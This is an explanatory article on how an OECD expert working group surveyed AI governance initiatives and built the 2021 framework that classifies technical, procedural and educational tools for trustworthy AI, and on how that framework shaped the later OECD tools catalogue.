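# How the OECD's Network of Experts on AI laid the groundwork for the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI

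## Who set out to collect tools for trustworthy AI, and why?

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is a public online collection of software, guidelines, standards, training material and measures for people who build or use artificial intelligence. It opened in 2023, but its design dates from 2020 and 2021, when a group of outside experts advised the OECD on what to include and how to describe each item.

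The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of 38 countries, founded in 1961, in which governments compare policies and agree on common standards. Its highest body is the Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission. The Council can adopt Decisions, which are legally binding on members, but on AI it adopted a Recommendation, which is not. The OECD still expects governments that sign up to a Recommendation to do their utmost to carry it out, and a member that does not intend to do so usually abstains.

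The OECD's Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments, and G20 leaders welcomed principles based on it a month later. By December 2023, all 38 OECD members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had adhered to it, according to the OECD's report to the Council (2024).

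One part of the Recommendation gives governments advice on matters such as research funding and skills. The other sets out five "values-based" principles. Most of their demands fall on "AI actors", the OECD's term for anyone who plays an active role in the life of an AI system, from planning it to running it. In the 2019 version they come to this:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: everyone with a stake in AI should steer it towards results that benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments.
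- Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. They should also put safeguards in place, such as leaving room for a human to decide.
- Transparency and explainability: AI actors should let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and should give those it affects enough information to understand the outcome and, if it harms them, to challenge it.
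- Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly throughout their lives, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks at every phase.
- Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles, each according to their role.

The OECD uses "trustworthy AI" to mean AI systems that embody these principles. The Council revised the text in November 2023 and May 2024. The 2024 revision moved traceability and risk management to the accountability principle, according to the OECD's current edition. The experts who designed the catalogue worked from the 2019 wording.

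### Why principles were not enough

Adam Murray, a US State Department official who went on to lead much of the work that followed, described agreement on the principles as, in a sense, "the easy part" in *The OECD Network of Experts on AI* (2020). The wording of the principles supports this view because it leaves many practical decisions open. On transparency, for instance, AI actors should give "meaningful information" that suits the situation and keeps pace with what is technically possible. A bank building a credit-scoring model can accept that and still not know which explanation method to run, what to record about its training data, or how much of this a rejected applicant needs to see.

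In the Recommendation itself, the Council instructed its Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), where government delegates deal with digital matters, to develop practical guidance on implementation and to report on progress by the end of 2019.

Companies had already released software that checks models for bias, standards bodies were drafting technical standards, and governments and trade unions had written guidelines. But information about such tools was "sparse, hard to find and often detached from broader international policy discussions", according to the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021). In other words, developers could not easily find or compare tools, and the officials negotiating AI policy knew little about what engineers and managers were already using.

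The OECD cited no study for this diagnosis, but the programme of its February 2020 meeting in Paris lends it some support. The OECD (2020) recorded that, in a single working session on trustworthy AI, the French defence and electronics company Thales presented a code of conduct, a Singaporean regulator presented a governance framework with a self-assessment guide, and OpenAI presented its use of model cards, short documents describing a model's purpose and limitations. Google, two standards bodies, the Council of Europe and UNESCO each described a separate initiative.

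There is later evidence for the first half of the problem. When the OECD questioned adhering governments in December 2023, some replied that they had trouble turning the values-based principles into practical measures because the principles were so high-level and wide-ranging. They were describing national policy, though, and software teams may have different difficulties.

### An observatory and a network of experts

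The OECD used the Paris meeting, held on 26–27 February 2020, to open its AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI) and to bring together its new Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI) for the first time. The Observatory is a website that brings together national AI policies, data on AI trends and the OECD's own analysis, and it now hosts the catalogue.

CDEP had decided to create ONE AI in July 2019. Murray, its first chair, said it had over 70 members in 2020. Member governments and the European Commission nominated experts, as did the four bodies that represent business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community in the committee's work. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, invited others to balance the disciplines and regions.

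The network was modelled on an earlier expert group, the AI Group of experts at the OECD (AIGO), which CDEP set up in 2018. This informal, temporary group brought together more than 50 people from all sectors, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and scoped the principles that became the Recommendation. In 2022 CDEP created the Working Party on AI Governance, which the OECD also abbreviates to AIGO. The Working Party is an official OECD body whose members, according to the OECD, are mainly national officials responsible for AI policy. In documents from 2019 or 2020, "AIGO" means the expert group, but after early 2022 it almost always means the Working Party.

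ONE AI could advise but had no power to decide. The 2021 paper on tools shows how the work was divided:

1. CDEP asked for it. Guidance on the values-based principles was one of three priorities that the committee gave the network for 2020.
2. The experts discussed the subject, gathered examples and judged them.
3. The Secretariat wrote the drafts. Under the timetable that the OECD published in the experts' concept note, it was to finish a progress report by 10 October 2020 and show it first to other policy communities inside the OECD, then to national delegations and advisory committees. Delegates would comment from late November.
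4. CDEP approved and declassified the paper, on 15 April 2021, and the Secretariat prepared it for publication that June.

According to the paper's foreword, the experts agreed on the draft on 5 May 2021, nearly three weeks after the committee had approved it. The foreword gives no reason for this order. The later agreement may have covered only final edits, but that is a guess.

Terms of reference that the OECD issued in 2024 give more detail on the experts' standing. Participants are unpaid volunteers who do not represent the OECD and cannot issue official guidance in its name. The co-chairs of a group aim for full consensus but can settle for "rough consensus", meaning that at least half the participants plus one agree. The Secretariat drafts the reports, which should reflect what the group discussed and chose. The OECD wrote these rules down after the group that designed the catalogue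 had closed, so they are only a rough guide to how that group worked in 2020. However, the division of labour matches that for the framework behind the catalogue, which experts shaped, officials drafted and governments approved.

### The working group

ONE AI split into three working groups in 2020. One built a scheme for classifying AI systems, and another studied how governments were carrying out the Recommendation's policy advice. The working group on implementing trustworthy AI, which OECD documents also call WG2 or ONE TAI, focused on the five values-based principles. Its mission was to identify "practical guidance and standard procedural approaches that lead to trustworthy AI".

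The task was still open when the members agreed on a concept note on 17 June 2020. In it, they asked whether AI raised concerns that earlier technologies had not, whether existing law already dealt with the risks, where business incentives were good enough to support self-regulation, and how to weigh the principles against one another when they conflict. They also asked which tools could help and what a framework for finding the right tool should contain. The 2021 paper addressed these last two questions but not the ones about law and self-regulation.

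According to the note, the members first planned a framework on OECD.AI with concrete examples of tools, and a report that would illustrate some useful initiatives, "as opposed to a comprehensive catalogue". The plan changed over the following year, while the group surveyed existing initiatives and worked out a common way to describe tools. By June 2021, the OECD was promising a regularly updated public database.

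Three people chaired the group at first: Murray, who was also the US delegate to CDEP; Carolyn Nguyen, director of technology policy at Microsoft; and Barry O'Brien, a government and regulatory affairs executive at IBM. According to the OECD's list of participants, all three had served on the 2018 expert group, so they had helped to scope the principles they were now in charge of putting into practice. Nguyen and O'Brien also worked for companies that publish the kind of tools the group was about to collect.

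The group met online, every three to four weeks from May 2020 according to the 2021 paper. But there were only ten meetings up to 5 May 2021 according to its foreword, an average of one every five to six weeks.

An annex to the paper lists the members and observers as of March 2021. It has 94 names, which fall into these groups:

| Group or delegation | Names | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| National delegations (17 countries) | 32 | The White House, the Danish Business Authority, Japan's communications ministry |
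| Business | 23 | Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM |
| Civil society and academia | 15 | Harvard University, Chatham House, The Future Society |
| OECD Secretariat | 9 | Policy staff, including Karine Perset, who ran OECD.AI |
| Technical community | 6 | IEEE, ISO/IEC, OpenAI |
| Other international bodies | 4 | UNESCO, the Inter-American Development Bank, the European Commission |
| Trade unions | 2 | The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD, the German Trade Union Confederation |
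| Other or no group given | 3 | Independent experts |

IEEE is a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards. ISO and IEC are international standards organisations. The chair and committee manager of their joint subcommittee on AI were both on the list.

The labels are loose. A national delegation could include people who were not officials. Ireland's two names, for example, were a computer science professor and a specialist in autonomous vehicles at the engineering firm Arup. DeepMind counted as business and OpenAI as technical community, though both were AI developers. Even so, the proportions are fairly clear. Leaving out the Secretariat, 23 of the 85 names, a little over a quarter, came from business and two from trade unions. Christina Colclough, who had represented a union federation on the 2018 group, was now there as an independent expert. The list does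 not record attendance, so it doesn't show how much each member took part in the discussions.

The group got a new name between June 2021, when the paper still used the old one, and March 2022. Andrew Wyckoff (2022), then the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, listed an "Expert Group on AI Tools & Accountability" in *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI*, a slide presentation dated 22 March. He listed it as supporting the new Working Party on AI Governance.

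The chairs changed too. The last three, according to the page for the OECD's *Working Group on Tools & Accountability*, were O'Brien; Nozha Boujemaa, who led digital ethics and responsible AI at IKEA Retail; and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. Boujemaa was another member of the 2018 group, where she had co-led the work on the life cycle of AI systems. Murray was no longer a chair, so none of the three was a government official.

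The OECD dates the end of the group's mandate to early 2023, but the group may have been winding down before that. A chart of the expert groups from 6 December 2022, in *OECD & Trustworthy AI* (Perset, 2022), no longer includes it and shows a group on AI risk and accountability instead. Boujemaa and Renda were later listed among the co-chairs of that group. The OECD describes the group's task as comparing the many standards and frameworks for managing AI risk and helping to make them compatible.

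## How did a survey of 75 initiatives lead to three types of tools?

The working group began with a survey. In the OECD's *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?*, the group's chairs recalled hoping for a "snapshot" of who was doing what, what was working and where the gaps were. The 2021 paper dates the survey to June 2020, but answers probably came in over the summer. According to the OECD's concept note, the group planned to collect them until mid-August. Google did not announce its Model Card Toolkit, one of the tools the paper credits to the survey, until July.

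The experts already had a rough idea of what they would find. For the network's first meeting in February 2020, the OECD had divided existing approaches among three sessions: one on principles, codes of conduct and governance; one on standards, certification and other technical work; and one on regulation, non-binding rules and research. The concept note then named nine kinds of practice, including guidelines, risk management, certifications and software tools. Most of these reappeared in the final classification. The group therefore used the survey more to find examples and decide what to leave out than to create the categories.

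### Who answered

The OECD's online form, "Practical use cases for implementation of the OECD AI Principles", invited "practical approaches and good practices" and gave development processes, codes of conduct, software tools and technical research as examples. An organisation could submit an initiative it had not built if it was directly involved or knew the work well, from using it or from research with the organisations implementing it. The initiative had to be in use or on its way into use, but not necessarily complete.

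Being in use is a weaker test than working well. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools from the research literature and found that only 36.3% came with any sign that their creators had checked whether people could use them or whether they had the promised effect.

The group received 75 submissions, according to the OECD's 2021 paper. Private companies sent 51% of them, groups that combined several kinds of organisation 13%, the technical community 11% and the public sector 7%. The remaining 18% came under "other", with no separate figures for universities, trade unions or civil society. Business's share of the submissions was about twice its share of the names on the working group's list.

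The organisations also marked which of the five values-based principles their initiative served. Transparency and explainability came first with 61% of submissions, followed by human-centred values and fairness (60%), accountability (43%), robustness, security and safety (40%), and inclusive growth and sustainable development (29%). Respondents could choose more than one principle, and chose about 2.3 on average. For example, a toolkit that finds bias and displays how a model behaves could count towards both of the leading principles. The figure for inclusive growth may be low because the principle is hard to turn into a tool, or because the organisations working on it did not hear of the survey.

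Answers about the AI system's life cycle were evenly spread, with each of the six stages, from planning and design to operation and monitoring, getting between 49% and 56%. Kuehnert and colleagues found a much less even spread, with most tools aimed at designers and developers who handle data and build models, and few at the early decision about whether to use AI at all. They searched different material several years later, which may partly explain the difference. But they also assigned the labels themselves, whereas the OECD relied on organisations to describe their own work, and those organisations had little reason to leave out a stage.

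The OECD had no complete list of tools from which to draw a sample, and organisations decided for themselves whether to answer, so the survey was not a census. The 2021 paper does not explain how organisations heard of the survey or how many the group approached. However, all eleven tools in its list of selected technical tools came from organisations with someone on the working group, counting LinkedIn as part of its owner, Microsoft. Several of these tools were well known and would have been reasonable choices anyway, but the pattern suggests that the survey spread largely through the network's own contacts.

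### Why the group kept only tools

Each expert in the review received six to eight randomly chosen submissions and rated how relevant each was to the principles, on a scale from "not so relevant" to "very relevant". The experts then noted the strengths, weaknesses and gaps that their submissions had in common. The OECD also asked for ideas on how to analyse the material and where countries might work together.

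Nobody could review a submission from their own organisation. An IBM employee, for example, could rate a competitor's toolkit but not one from IBM. The experts completed 254 reviews, an average of 3.4 per submission. If each reviewer finished their full share, between 32 and 42 people took part, fewer than half of the 85 people outside the Secretariat on the group's March 2021 list.

The paper gives no ratings from this exercise. More important for the catalogue, reviewers repeatedly complained that the submissions were too different to compare. Some organisations had sent software that anyone could use to check their own model for bias. Others had described an AI system they used to prevent fraud or detect disease, and a few had sent little more than a report drawing attention to an issue. A reviewer could judge each submission on its own terms, but it makes little sense to rank a bias toolkit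 against a fraud detector.

The group therefore split the submissions into tools, use cases and other material such as reports, and continued only with the tools. It defined tools as instruments and structured methods that others can use to help implement the AI Principles. Under this definition, a tool has to be structured enough for one organisation to pass on to another, and it has to serve the principles. A fraud detector might meet the first condition, since a bank could sell it to other banks, but it doesn't meet the second because its purpose is to catch fraud.

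The OECD had partly caused this mixture. Its form had "use cases" in the title, and the concept note had asked both for use cases that illustrated the principles and for tools that could help implement them. An organisation that described its disease-detection system was therefore answering a question the OECD had asked.

Dropping the use cases allowed the group to develop a common description, but it also set aside accounts of AI at work in particular settings, where people have to apply the principles. The OECD later reused the term "use case" in the catalogue with a narrower meaning, a user's account of applying a listed tool, such as a bias-mitigation tool in disease detection.

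The survey's percentages cover all 75 submissions, including those the group dropped, so the 61% figure for transparency is not the share of tools that addressed it.

### Technical, procedural and educational tools

The group sorted the remaining tools by the kind of help they give. Under the three types it listed 19 subtypes:

| Type | What the tools do | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical (6) | Deal with a technical property of an AI system, such as bias, explainability or security | Toolkits and software; technical documentation; technical certification; technical standards; product development/lifecycle tools; technical validation tools |
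| Procedural (9) | Guide the way an organisation builds, introduces or manages AI | Guidelines; codes of conduct for particular sectors; collective agreements; governance frameworks; risk management tools; product development/lifecycle tools; process standards; documentation of processes; certification |
| Educational (4) | Inform or train people who work with AI or feel its effects | Change management processes; capacity and awareness building; inclusive design guidance; educational materials and training programmes |

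IBM's AI Fairness 360 is a typical technical tool. It is open-source software with about 70 measures of bias and 10 algorithms for reducing it. A developer might use one of the measures to compare how often a model approves loans for men and for women, apply an algorithm to the training data or the model, and then measure again. Another IBM toolkit tests how well models resist attacks, including inputs designed to fool them and corrupted training data. Technical tools also include written standards, such as an IEEE standard that sets out measurable, testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems.

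Procedural tools are mostly documents. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, wrote guidance on building and running AI systems so that people can get an explanation of decisions that affect them. Denmark offered companies two six-question tests, one on bias and one on transparency, that end with recommendations. The German Trade Union Confederation contributed guidelines for introducing AI in the workplace.

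The best-known educational example is Finland's *Elements of AI*, a set of free online courses that teach the public what AI is and how people create it. Denmark also had a game that took small and medium-sized businesses through common ethical dilemmas in working with data.

The boundary between technical and procedural tools is blurred. "Product development/lifecycle tools" appear under both types, although the 2021 framework's list of subtypes includes them only once. Certification, documentation and standards each have technical and procedural versions. The difference is clear enough in principle, since a technical standard sets requirements for the system, while a process standard sets them for the people and organisation around it.

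The OECD classified Google's Model Card Toolkit, for recording essential facts about a model, as a technical tool, and Microsoft's *Datasheets for Datasets*, for recording facts about training data, as a procedural one. This may be because Google's toolkit includes software that helps produce the record, but the OECD describes the toolkit as a documentation framework. A user looking for help with documentation would have to search both types. The categories also leave out technical research and existing regulation, which the concept note had mentioned.

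The types differ more clearly in who made the tools. According to the OECD, a sizeable proportion of the technical tools came from large companies such as IBM, Google and Microsoft, while the procedural ones came from a wider range of bodies, including governments and trade unions. Among the examples printed in the paper, companies made ten of the eleven technical tools but only four of the eleven procedural ones, and none of the four educational tools bears a company's name. The OECD chose these examples as illustrations, so the proportions among all the tools submitted may differ.

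Many of the technical tools were open source, which lets others adopt them freely and help fix faults. It also means a small number of companies had a large part in deciding which problems the available software could measure.

An academic survey, *Trustworthy AI* (2021), repeated the three types of tools within months of the OECD paper. The catalogue still used them in July 2025, when Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues took their data from it for *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (2026).

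### What came from outside

The OECD supplemented the experts' work with research from three other bodies, though its paper does not specify what it took from each. Two of them had compiled their own collections, which are also useful for comparison with the 75 submissions.

The first collection came from The Future Society, a non-profit working for the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative launched in June 2020. Its *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI* (2020) covered 214 initiatives: 120 ethical frameworks, 117 governance mechanisms and 52 applied projects for social good, with some in more than one category. The OECD similarly separated tools from use cases, but The Future Society kept the applied projects in its collection. It also recorded each initiative's sector, country of origin, target audience and stage of development, and the 2021 framework has fields for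 all of these. The two efforts also shared people, with Murray and Perset observing the partnership's working group and The Future Society's founder, Nicolas Miailhe, belonging to the OECD's.

The Future Society searched more actively than the OECD had. Its staff started from published inventories, looked for initiatives in countries underrepresented there, and asked experts for additions. Over 58% of the initiatives still came from Europe and North America and only 1.4% from Africa, which The Future Society attributed partly to the backgrounds and languages of the people involved. Sending the OECD's survey to more people probably wouldn't have been enough to get a representative picture of the world's tools.

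Researchers at Arizona State University compiled a collection larger than the OECD's, covering "soft law", or programmes that set expectations for AI but that governments cannot directly enforce. They found 634 such programmes from 2001 to 2019. The public sector had created 7% of the submissions to the OECD survey, but 36% of the soft law programmes, according to Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*.

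The OECD's survey may well have underrepresented governments, but that gap doesn't show by how much, because the two projects counted different things. According to the OECD's *Soft law 2.0*, 79% of the Arizona programmes were principles, recommendations or strategies, many of which would be too general to count as tools. Only about 16% were standards, certification or voluntary programmes, or professional guidelines or codes of conduct. The Arizona project had no category for software, which was prominent among the OECD's technical tools.

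The third body was the Open Community for Ethics in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (OCEANIS), a forum that IEEE helped found in 2018. It brings together organisations interested in using standards to address ethical questions about these systems.

A separate project by Business at OECD, which represents companies in the OECD's work, began in 2021, too late to shape the three types, but it contributed to the planned database. *Implementing the OECD AI Principles* (Evgeniou and Boza, 2022) presented case studies of seven companies: Amazon Web Services, AXA, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NEC and PwC. Theodoros Evgeniou, a professor at the business school INSEAD, was also a member of the working group. He and Boza used structured interviews to find out how each tool worked, who used it and what difficulties arose.

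Although the companies were describing their own products, the interviews revealed practical limits that a tool's category does not show. Meta had expected to use one method to develop all its explanations of why users see particular content, but found it needed a different one for each case. AXA's Fairness Compass, a decision tree for choosing a suitable definition of fairness, worked only for models that sort cases into classes, and data scientists still had to work out how to meet the definition they chose.

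## How does the 2021 framework describe a tool?

The OECD published the framework on 28 June 2021 as Digital Economy Paper No. 312, *Tools for trustworthy AI: A framework to compare implementation tools for trustworthy AI systems*. On 25 May, the OECD (2021) had released a sample of tools described with the framework. The June publication was on the schedule the working group had set a year before.

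The framework is essentially a form. It fits on one page and has 25 fields in seven groups, which the OECD calls dimensions. Six fields, such as the tool's name, are open, and the other 19 have set options. Because every toolmaker answers the same questions, a user can compare a piece of software with a training course, at least on basic points such as who it is for and what it costs. These are the fields on the OECD's form, with the decisions each dimension could help a user make:

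| Dimension | Fields | What a user could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Description (3) | Name; link; short description | Whether the tool deserves a closer look |
| Origin (5) | Organisation; its stakeholder group; country or region; date of first publication; contact email (not for public use) | Whether to trust the source, and whether the tool might be out of date |
| Categorisation (2) | Type of approach (technical, procedural or educational); type of tool | Whether to look for software, a document or training |
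| Scope (7) | Technology platform; target stakeholder group; policy area; geographical scope; target users; affected stakeholders; life cycle stages | Whether the tool suits their sector, country, staff and stage of work |
| Alignment with international AI principles (1) | Relevance to each principle | Which principles the tool could help with |
| Adoption potential (5) | Maturity; how far the tool is kept up to date; legal conditions of use; resources needed; people who must take part | Whether they can afford the tool and are able to run it |
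| Implementation incentives (2) | Expected benefits; enforcement mechanisms | Whether the tool is worth the effort, and whether anyone will check that people follow it |

### Finding a tool that fits

Several easily confused fields concern people. For a guide to workplace monitoring software, the target stakeholder group might be private companies, the target users might be HR managers, and the affected stakeholders might be employees. The guide's maker might add under adoption potential that trade unions need to take part. A union official could then search for tools that affect employees, even if the users are managers.

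Some of the options are broad. "Private sector" covers both start-ups and multinationals, although the group's concept note had asked which approaches suit small and medium-sized businesses. The named options for affected stakeholders are employees, consumers, management, regulators and "specific policy communities". Someone denied a state benefit by an automated system would probably fall under "other".

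The life cycle field is useful for teams that already know where their problem lies. It has six stages, and the group built on the 2018 expert group's work on the life cycle. For a bank's credit-scoring model, they might work like this:

1. Planning and design: the bank decides what the model should predict and whether it needs AI at all.
2. Data collection and processing: staff gather and clean past loan records, and check whether some kinds of applicant are missing.
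3. Model building and interpretation: developers train the model and work out which factors drive its scores.
4. Verification and validation: testers measure how accurate the model is and whether it makes more mistakes for some groups than for others.
5. Deployment: the bank connects the model to its application process and prepares staff to use it.
6. Operation and monitoring: the bank watches the model in use, for example in case a recession makes the old loan records misleading.

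A toolmaker can choose several stages or "all stages". If the bank's model is already running, a monitoring tool will probably help more than a planning checklist.

The form has no field for the kind of AI system a tool works on, so a user cannot filter by type of model, input data or task. An OECD blog post by the group's chairs nevertheless recommends the framework for finding tools "according to AI system characteristics and contexts". Another ONE AI group was classifying AI systems by these features at the time, and the OECD expected the two projects to inform each other, according to its concept note.

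The user can find this information only in the short description, and only if the tool's maker included it. In its description of a Google explainability service, for example, the paper notes that the service works with models trained on tables, images and text. A developer with an image-recognition model would need to know that before anything else on the form.

### Eleven grades in one field

The alignment dimension has one field, in which the toolmaker grades the tool's relevance to each of eleven items. Ten come from the OECD's Recommendation: the five values-based principles and the five recommendations to governments. The other is "human agency and oversight", one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI in the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines.

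The requirement calls for AI systems that let people make informed decisions, support people's fundamental rights and are subject to human oversight. This oversight can take three forms. With a "human in the loop", a person can step into each decision. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and can intervene. With a "human in command", people control the system's overall use, including whether to use it.

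The OECD added this item "for completeness" after drawing up the rest of the list, according to a note in its paper. The OECD AI Principles already partly covered it, since their human-centred values include safeguards that allow a human to decide. A separate grade makes it easier to find oversight tools, such as dashboards that let people inspect how a model performs. However, the form lists the item among the "values-based principles", so a user could mistake it for a sixth OECD principle. The paper doesn't explain why the OECD took only this one of the Commission's seven requirements, but it may be because the others overlap more with the OECD's own list.

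The grades are separate, so they cannot show when principles conflict. A tool that reveals more about how a model works might be highly relevant to transparency but also make the model easier to attack. The concept note included the question of how to balance the principles in such cases, but the form has no field for trade-offs.

### What it takes to use a tool

The fields on adoption are probably the most practical. The maturity options run from "project stage" through "running code" to "implemented in multiple projects", with another for tools that are no longer relevant. The maker also states whether the tool is regularly updated and whether users pay a subscription, buy a licence or get it free.

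The resources field covers IT skills, knowledge of the subject area, data, IT infrastructure, operational infrastructure and money. Even a free tool can require resources that an organisation lacks. For example, a small charity could download an open-source fairness toolkit but have nobody who can run it or interpret the results.

The last dimension covers reasons to use the tool. The maker can choose from six benefits: a lower risk of system failure, lower costs, faster implementation, better results, easier scaling and responsible implementation. Most of these benefit the organisation running the AI system, which makes sense if the aim is to persuade it to adopt the tool. No option specifically mentions less discrimination or better working conditions, though "responsible implementation" could include both.

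Enforcement mechanisms include ethics boards, certification, government regulation and collective agreements. A works council choosing between two similar sets of guidelines might prefer the one with a body to hear complaints.

### Two tools on the same form

Entries in the catalogue can differ as much as the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit and the Negotia AI Governance System. LinkedIn's toolkit is software for developers. The OECD's *The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT)*, a later entry in the catalogue, describes it as a library for the programming language Scala and for Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. The toolkit measures fairness and reduces bias, and its checks can start with the training data, before there is a model to test.

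The system from Negotia, a Norwegian trade union, is meant to help unions, workers and managers govern AI at work, partly by improving workers' understanding of it. *Co-governing the digitalisation of work* (2025), a workshop proposal for the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), describes a more recent guide by Negotia and two other Norwegian unions, which gives an idea of how a union might do this. The guide consists of themes and questions for managers and workers to discuss when an employer introduces algorithmic management.

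The 2021 paper and the chairs' blog post give these values for the two tools:

| Dimension | LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit | Negotia AI Governance System |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Measures fairness, by many definitions, in large-scale machine learning | Helps unions, workers and managers govern AI in the workplace |
| Origin | Private sector | Led by trade unions, with private and public sector partners in Norway |
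| Categorisation | Technical; a toolkit | Procedural and educational |
| Scope | International | National |
| Adoption potential | In use in several projects; open source | Project stage |
| Implementation incentives | At least two expected benefits; no explicit enforcement mechanism | At least two expected benefits; explicit enforcement mechanisms planned |

This helps users judge whether a tool suits their needs and is ready to use. A company that wants to check a model for bias could try LinkedIn's toolkit straight away, provided its developers work with the right software. An employer about to introduce scheduling software might find Negotia's approach more relevant, but would have to wait for it or contact the people developing it.

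The form is less helpful with the next step. LinkedIn's toolkit offers many definitions of fairness, and developers still have to choose the one that suits their case. An employer would also need to know what Negotia's enforcement mechanisms involve and whether they would work in other countries, where unions may have less influence than in Norway.

Negotia's system was also hard to classify. The OECD classes it as both a procedural and an educational tool in its tables of examples, but only as an educational tool in its description of the framework's test.

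### The test on seven tools

The chairs' blog post describes a test on four tools: LinkedIn's, Negotia's, an IEEE ethics certification programme and a Danish game about data ethics. The paper reports on seven, adding Google's Model Card Toolkit, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Microsoft's *Datasheets for Datasets*. This raised the private sector's share from one in four to four in seven. The other three of the seven came from the technical community, the public sector and the mixed group behind Negotia's system.

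According to the OECD, five of the seven tools were highly relevant to human-centred values and accountability, and four were highly relevant to the recommendation to governments on skills and jobs. All seven needed medium or high levels of subject knowledge and data, but low or medium funding. The most common expected benefit was a lower risk of system failure, followed by better results.

The three tools with explicit enforcement mechanisms were the Danish game, Negotia's system and IEEE's certification programme. None of the four company tools had one. This may be because three of the four were technical tools, which people can use without agreeing to any rules.

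These totals are a poor guide to tools in general, because the OECD chose the seven tools to illustrate different types, purposes and makers. The chairs wrote that the test helped to show the framework's "effectiveness and comparative value". The test did show that the makers of very different tools could describe them on the same form. Experts also tested and revised the framework several times, but the paper reports no trial in which users searched for a tool and then checked whether it met their needs.

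### Comparing tools without rating them

According to the paper, the framework is not designed to assess a tool's quality or completeness. The OECD's web page announcing the paper, *From principles to practice*, repeats this limit but is easier to misread, because it also presents "a framework to evaluate approaches to trustworthy AI" that helps practitioners find out how well a tool supports the principles. The only field that comes close to such an evaluation is the relevance grade, but a tool can be highly relevant to fairness and still measure it badly.

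In the test, representatives of the organisations that made the tools filled in the entries. In the earlier review of the survey, the working group had barred experts from rating their own organisation's submissions to avoid bias. Anyone can check a tool's licence or publication date, but makers have a reason to be generous when they describe its relevance, its benefits and the resources it needs. The paper calls the resource ratings "subjective assessments". Even honest makers could disagree about what counts as "medium" expertise.

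The paper doesn't explain why the OECD chose to describe tools without rating them, but one plausible reason is that the tools vary so widely. It is hard to think of a single test that would suit a bias toolkit, a collective agreement and an online course, and a framework that required one might have had to leave out most procedural and educational tools. Evgeniou and Boza likewise heard in several of their interviews that no single methodology suited every case.

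Neutrality probably mattered too. Member governments and companies had both submitted tools, so a rating system could have required the Secretariat to rate a Danish government test below a British one, or Microsoft's toolkit below IBM's, while an employee of each company was co-chairing the group.

Testing software properly is also expensive. It takes engineers, data and time, and somebody has to repeat the work when the software changes. A form that toolmakers fill in themselves costs little, and they know their tools better than the Secretariat does. A later comment by Karine Perset, who ran OECD.AI, fits the points about cost and neutrality. She said that the OECD could not vet every tool in the catalogue and did not endorse or recommend any of them, according to Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*.

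These are good reasons for the OECD not to rate tools itself, but weaker reasons for leaving out evidence that others had gathered. The form could have had a field for independent tests or published evaluations, with "none" as a possible answer, without the OECD having to judge the results. The maturity field is the nearest substitute, but it shows only that people have used a tool, not that it worked.

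Under the 2021 framework, makers record a claimed benefit in the same way as a demonstrated one. Negotia's system was still a project and LinkedIn's toolkit was already in use, yet both had at least two expected benefits. A maker that had run a careful trial and one that had tested nothing could both have chosen "reduction in risk of AI system failure", and a user would have seen no difference.

The OECD planned to add users' accounts of the actual benefits and costs later, and *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) proposed adding validity, user reviews and conflicts of interest to the framework itself. The catalogue entry for Negotia's system (OECD, *Negotia AI Governance System*) repeats the 2021 description word for word and has no accounts from users. An employer reading it would learn what the system is meant to do, but not whether any workplace has tried it.

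## What became of the design when the catalogue opened?

In the 2021 paper, the OECD planned how to run the public database as well as how to describe the tools. Most of the plan survived, as a comparison with the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* shows:

| Feature | 2021 plan | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits tools | The organisations that made them | Makers and third parties; the OECD also collects some automatically |
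| Check before publication | By the Secretariat, for accuracy and neutrality | By the Secretariat, for "accuracy and objectivity" |
| Review | Biannual | Biannual, with help from the bodies that represent business, civil society and trade unions at the OECD |
| Removal | After two years without an update | The same |
| Users' accounts of tools | To come later | Anyone can submit a "use case", which the OECD links to the tool |
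| Metrics | Not in the plan | Anyone can submit a measure or formula |

The catalogue opened at least a year and a half after the paper. On 6 December 2022, Perset still gave the launch date as "December 2022 or January 2023 (TBC)". Kaye and Dixon date the launch to 2023, so January is more likely than December, unless the OECD postponed it again. The OECD's description of the catalogue doesn't give an exact launch date or the number of tools at the opening.

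The OECD had started filling the database long before the catalogue opened to the public. Kaye and Dixon cite entries from February 2022 for IBM's AI Fairness 360 and for Aequitas, a bias toolkit from the University of Chicago. The working group therefore still existed when the first tools were added, but its mandate ended at about the time the public could start using them.

### What the OECD kept and what it changed

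The OECD describes the catalogue's classification as "largely based" on the working group's framework, and the submission form supports this. Its questions still fall under headings such as origin, scope, "adoptability" and implementation incentives. Contributors get 80 words for a short description. They must also state their relation to the tool, which none of the 25 fields in the 2021 framework covered.

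The field on AI principles, where makers were supposed to grade a tool's relevance to eleven items, changed the most. The form now has a heading for "usage rights & objectives", and tools in the catalogue carry labels for narrower objectives such as fairness, privacy and digital security. Transparency and explainability, which form a single OECD principle, are separate objectives, so someone who has to explain a model's decisions can skip tools that only document its training data. But unlike a grade, a label doesn't show how relevant a tool is to an objective.

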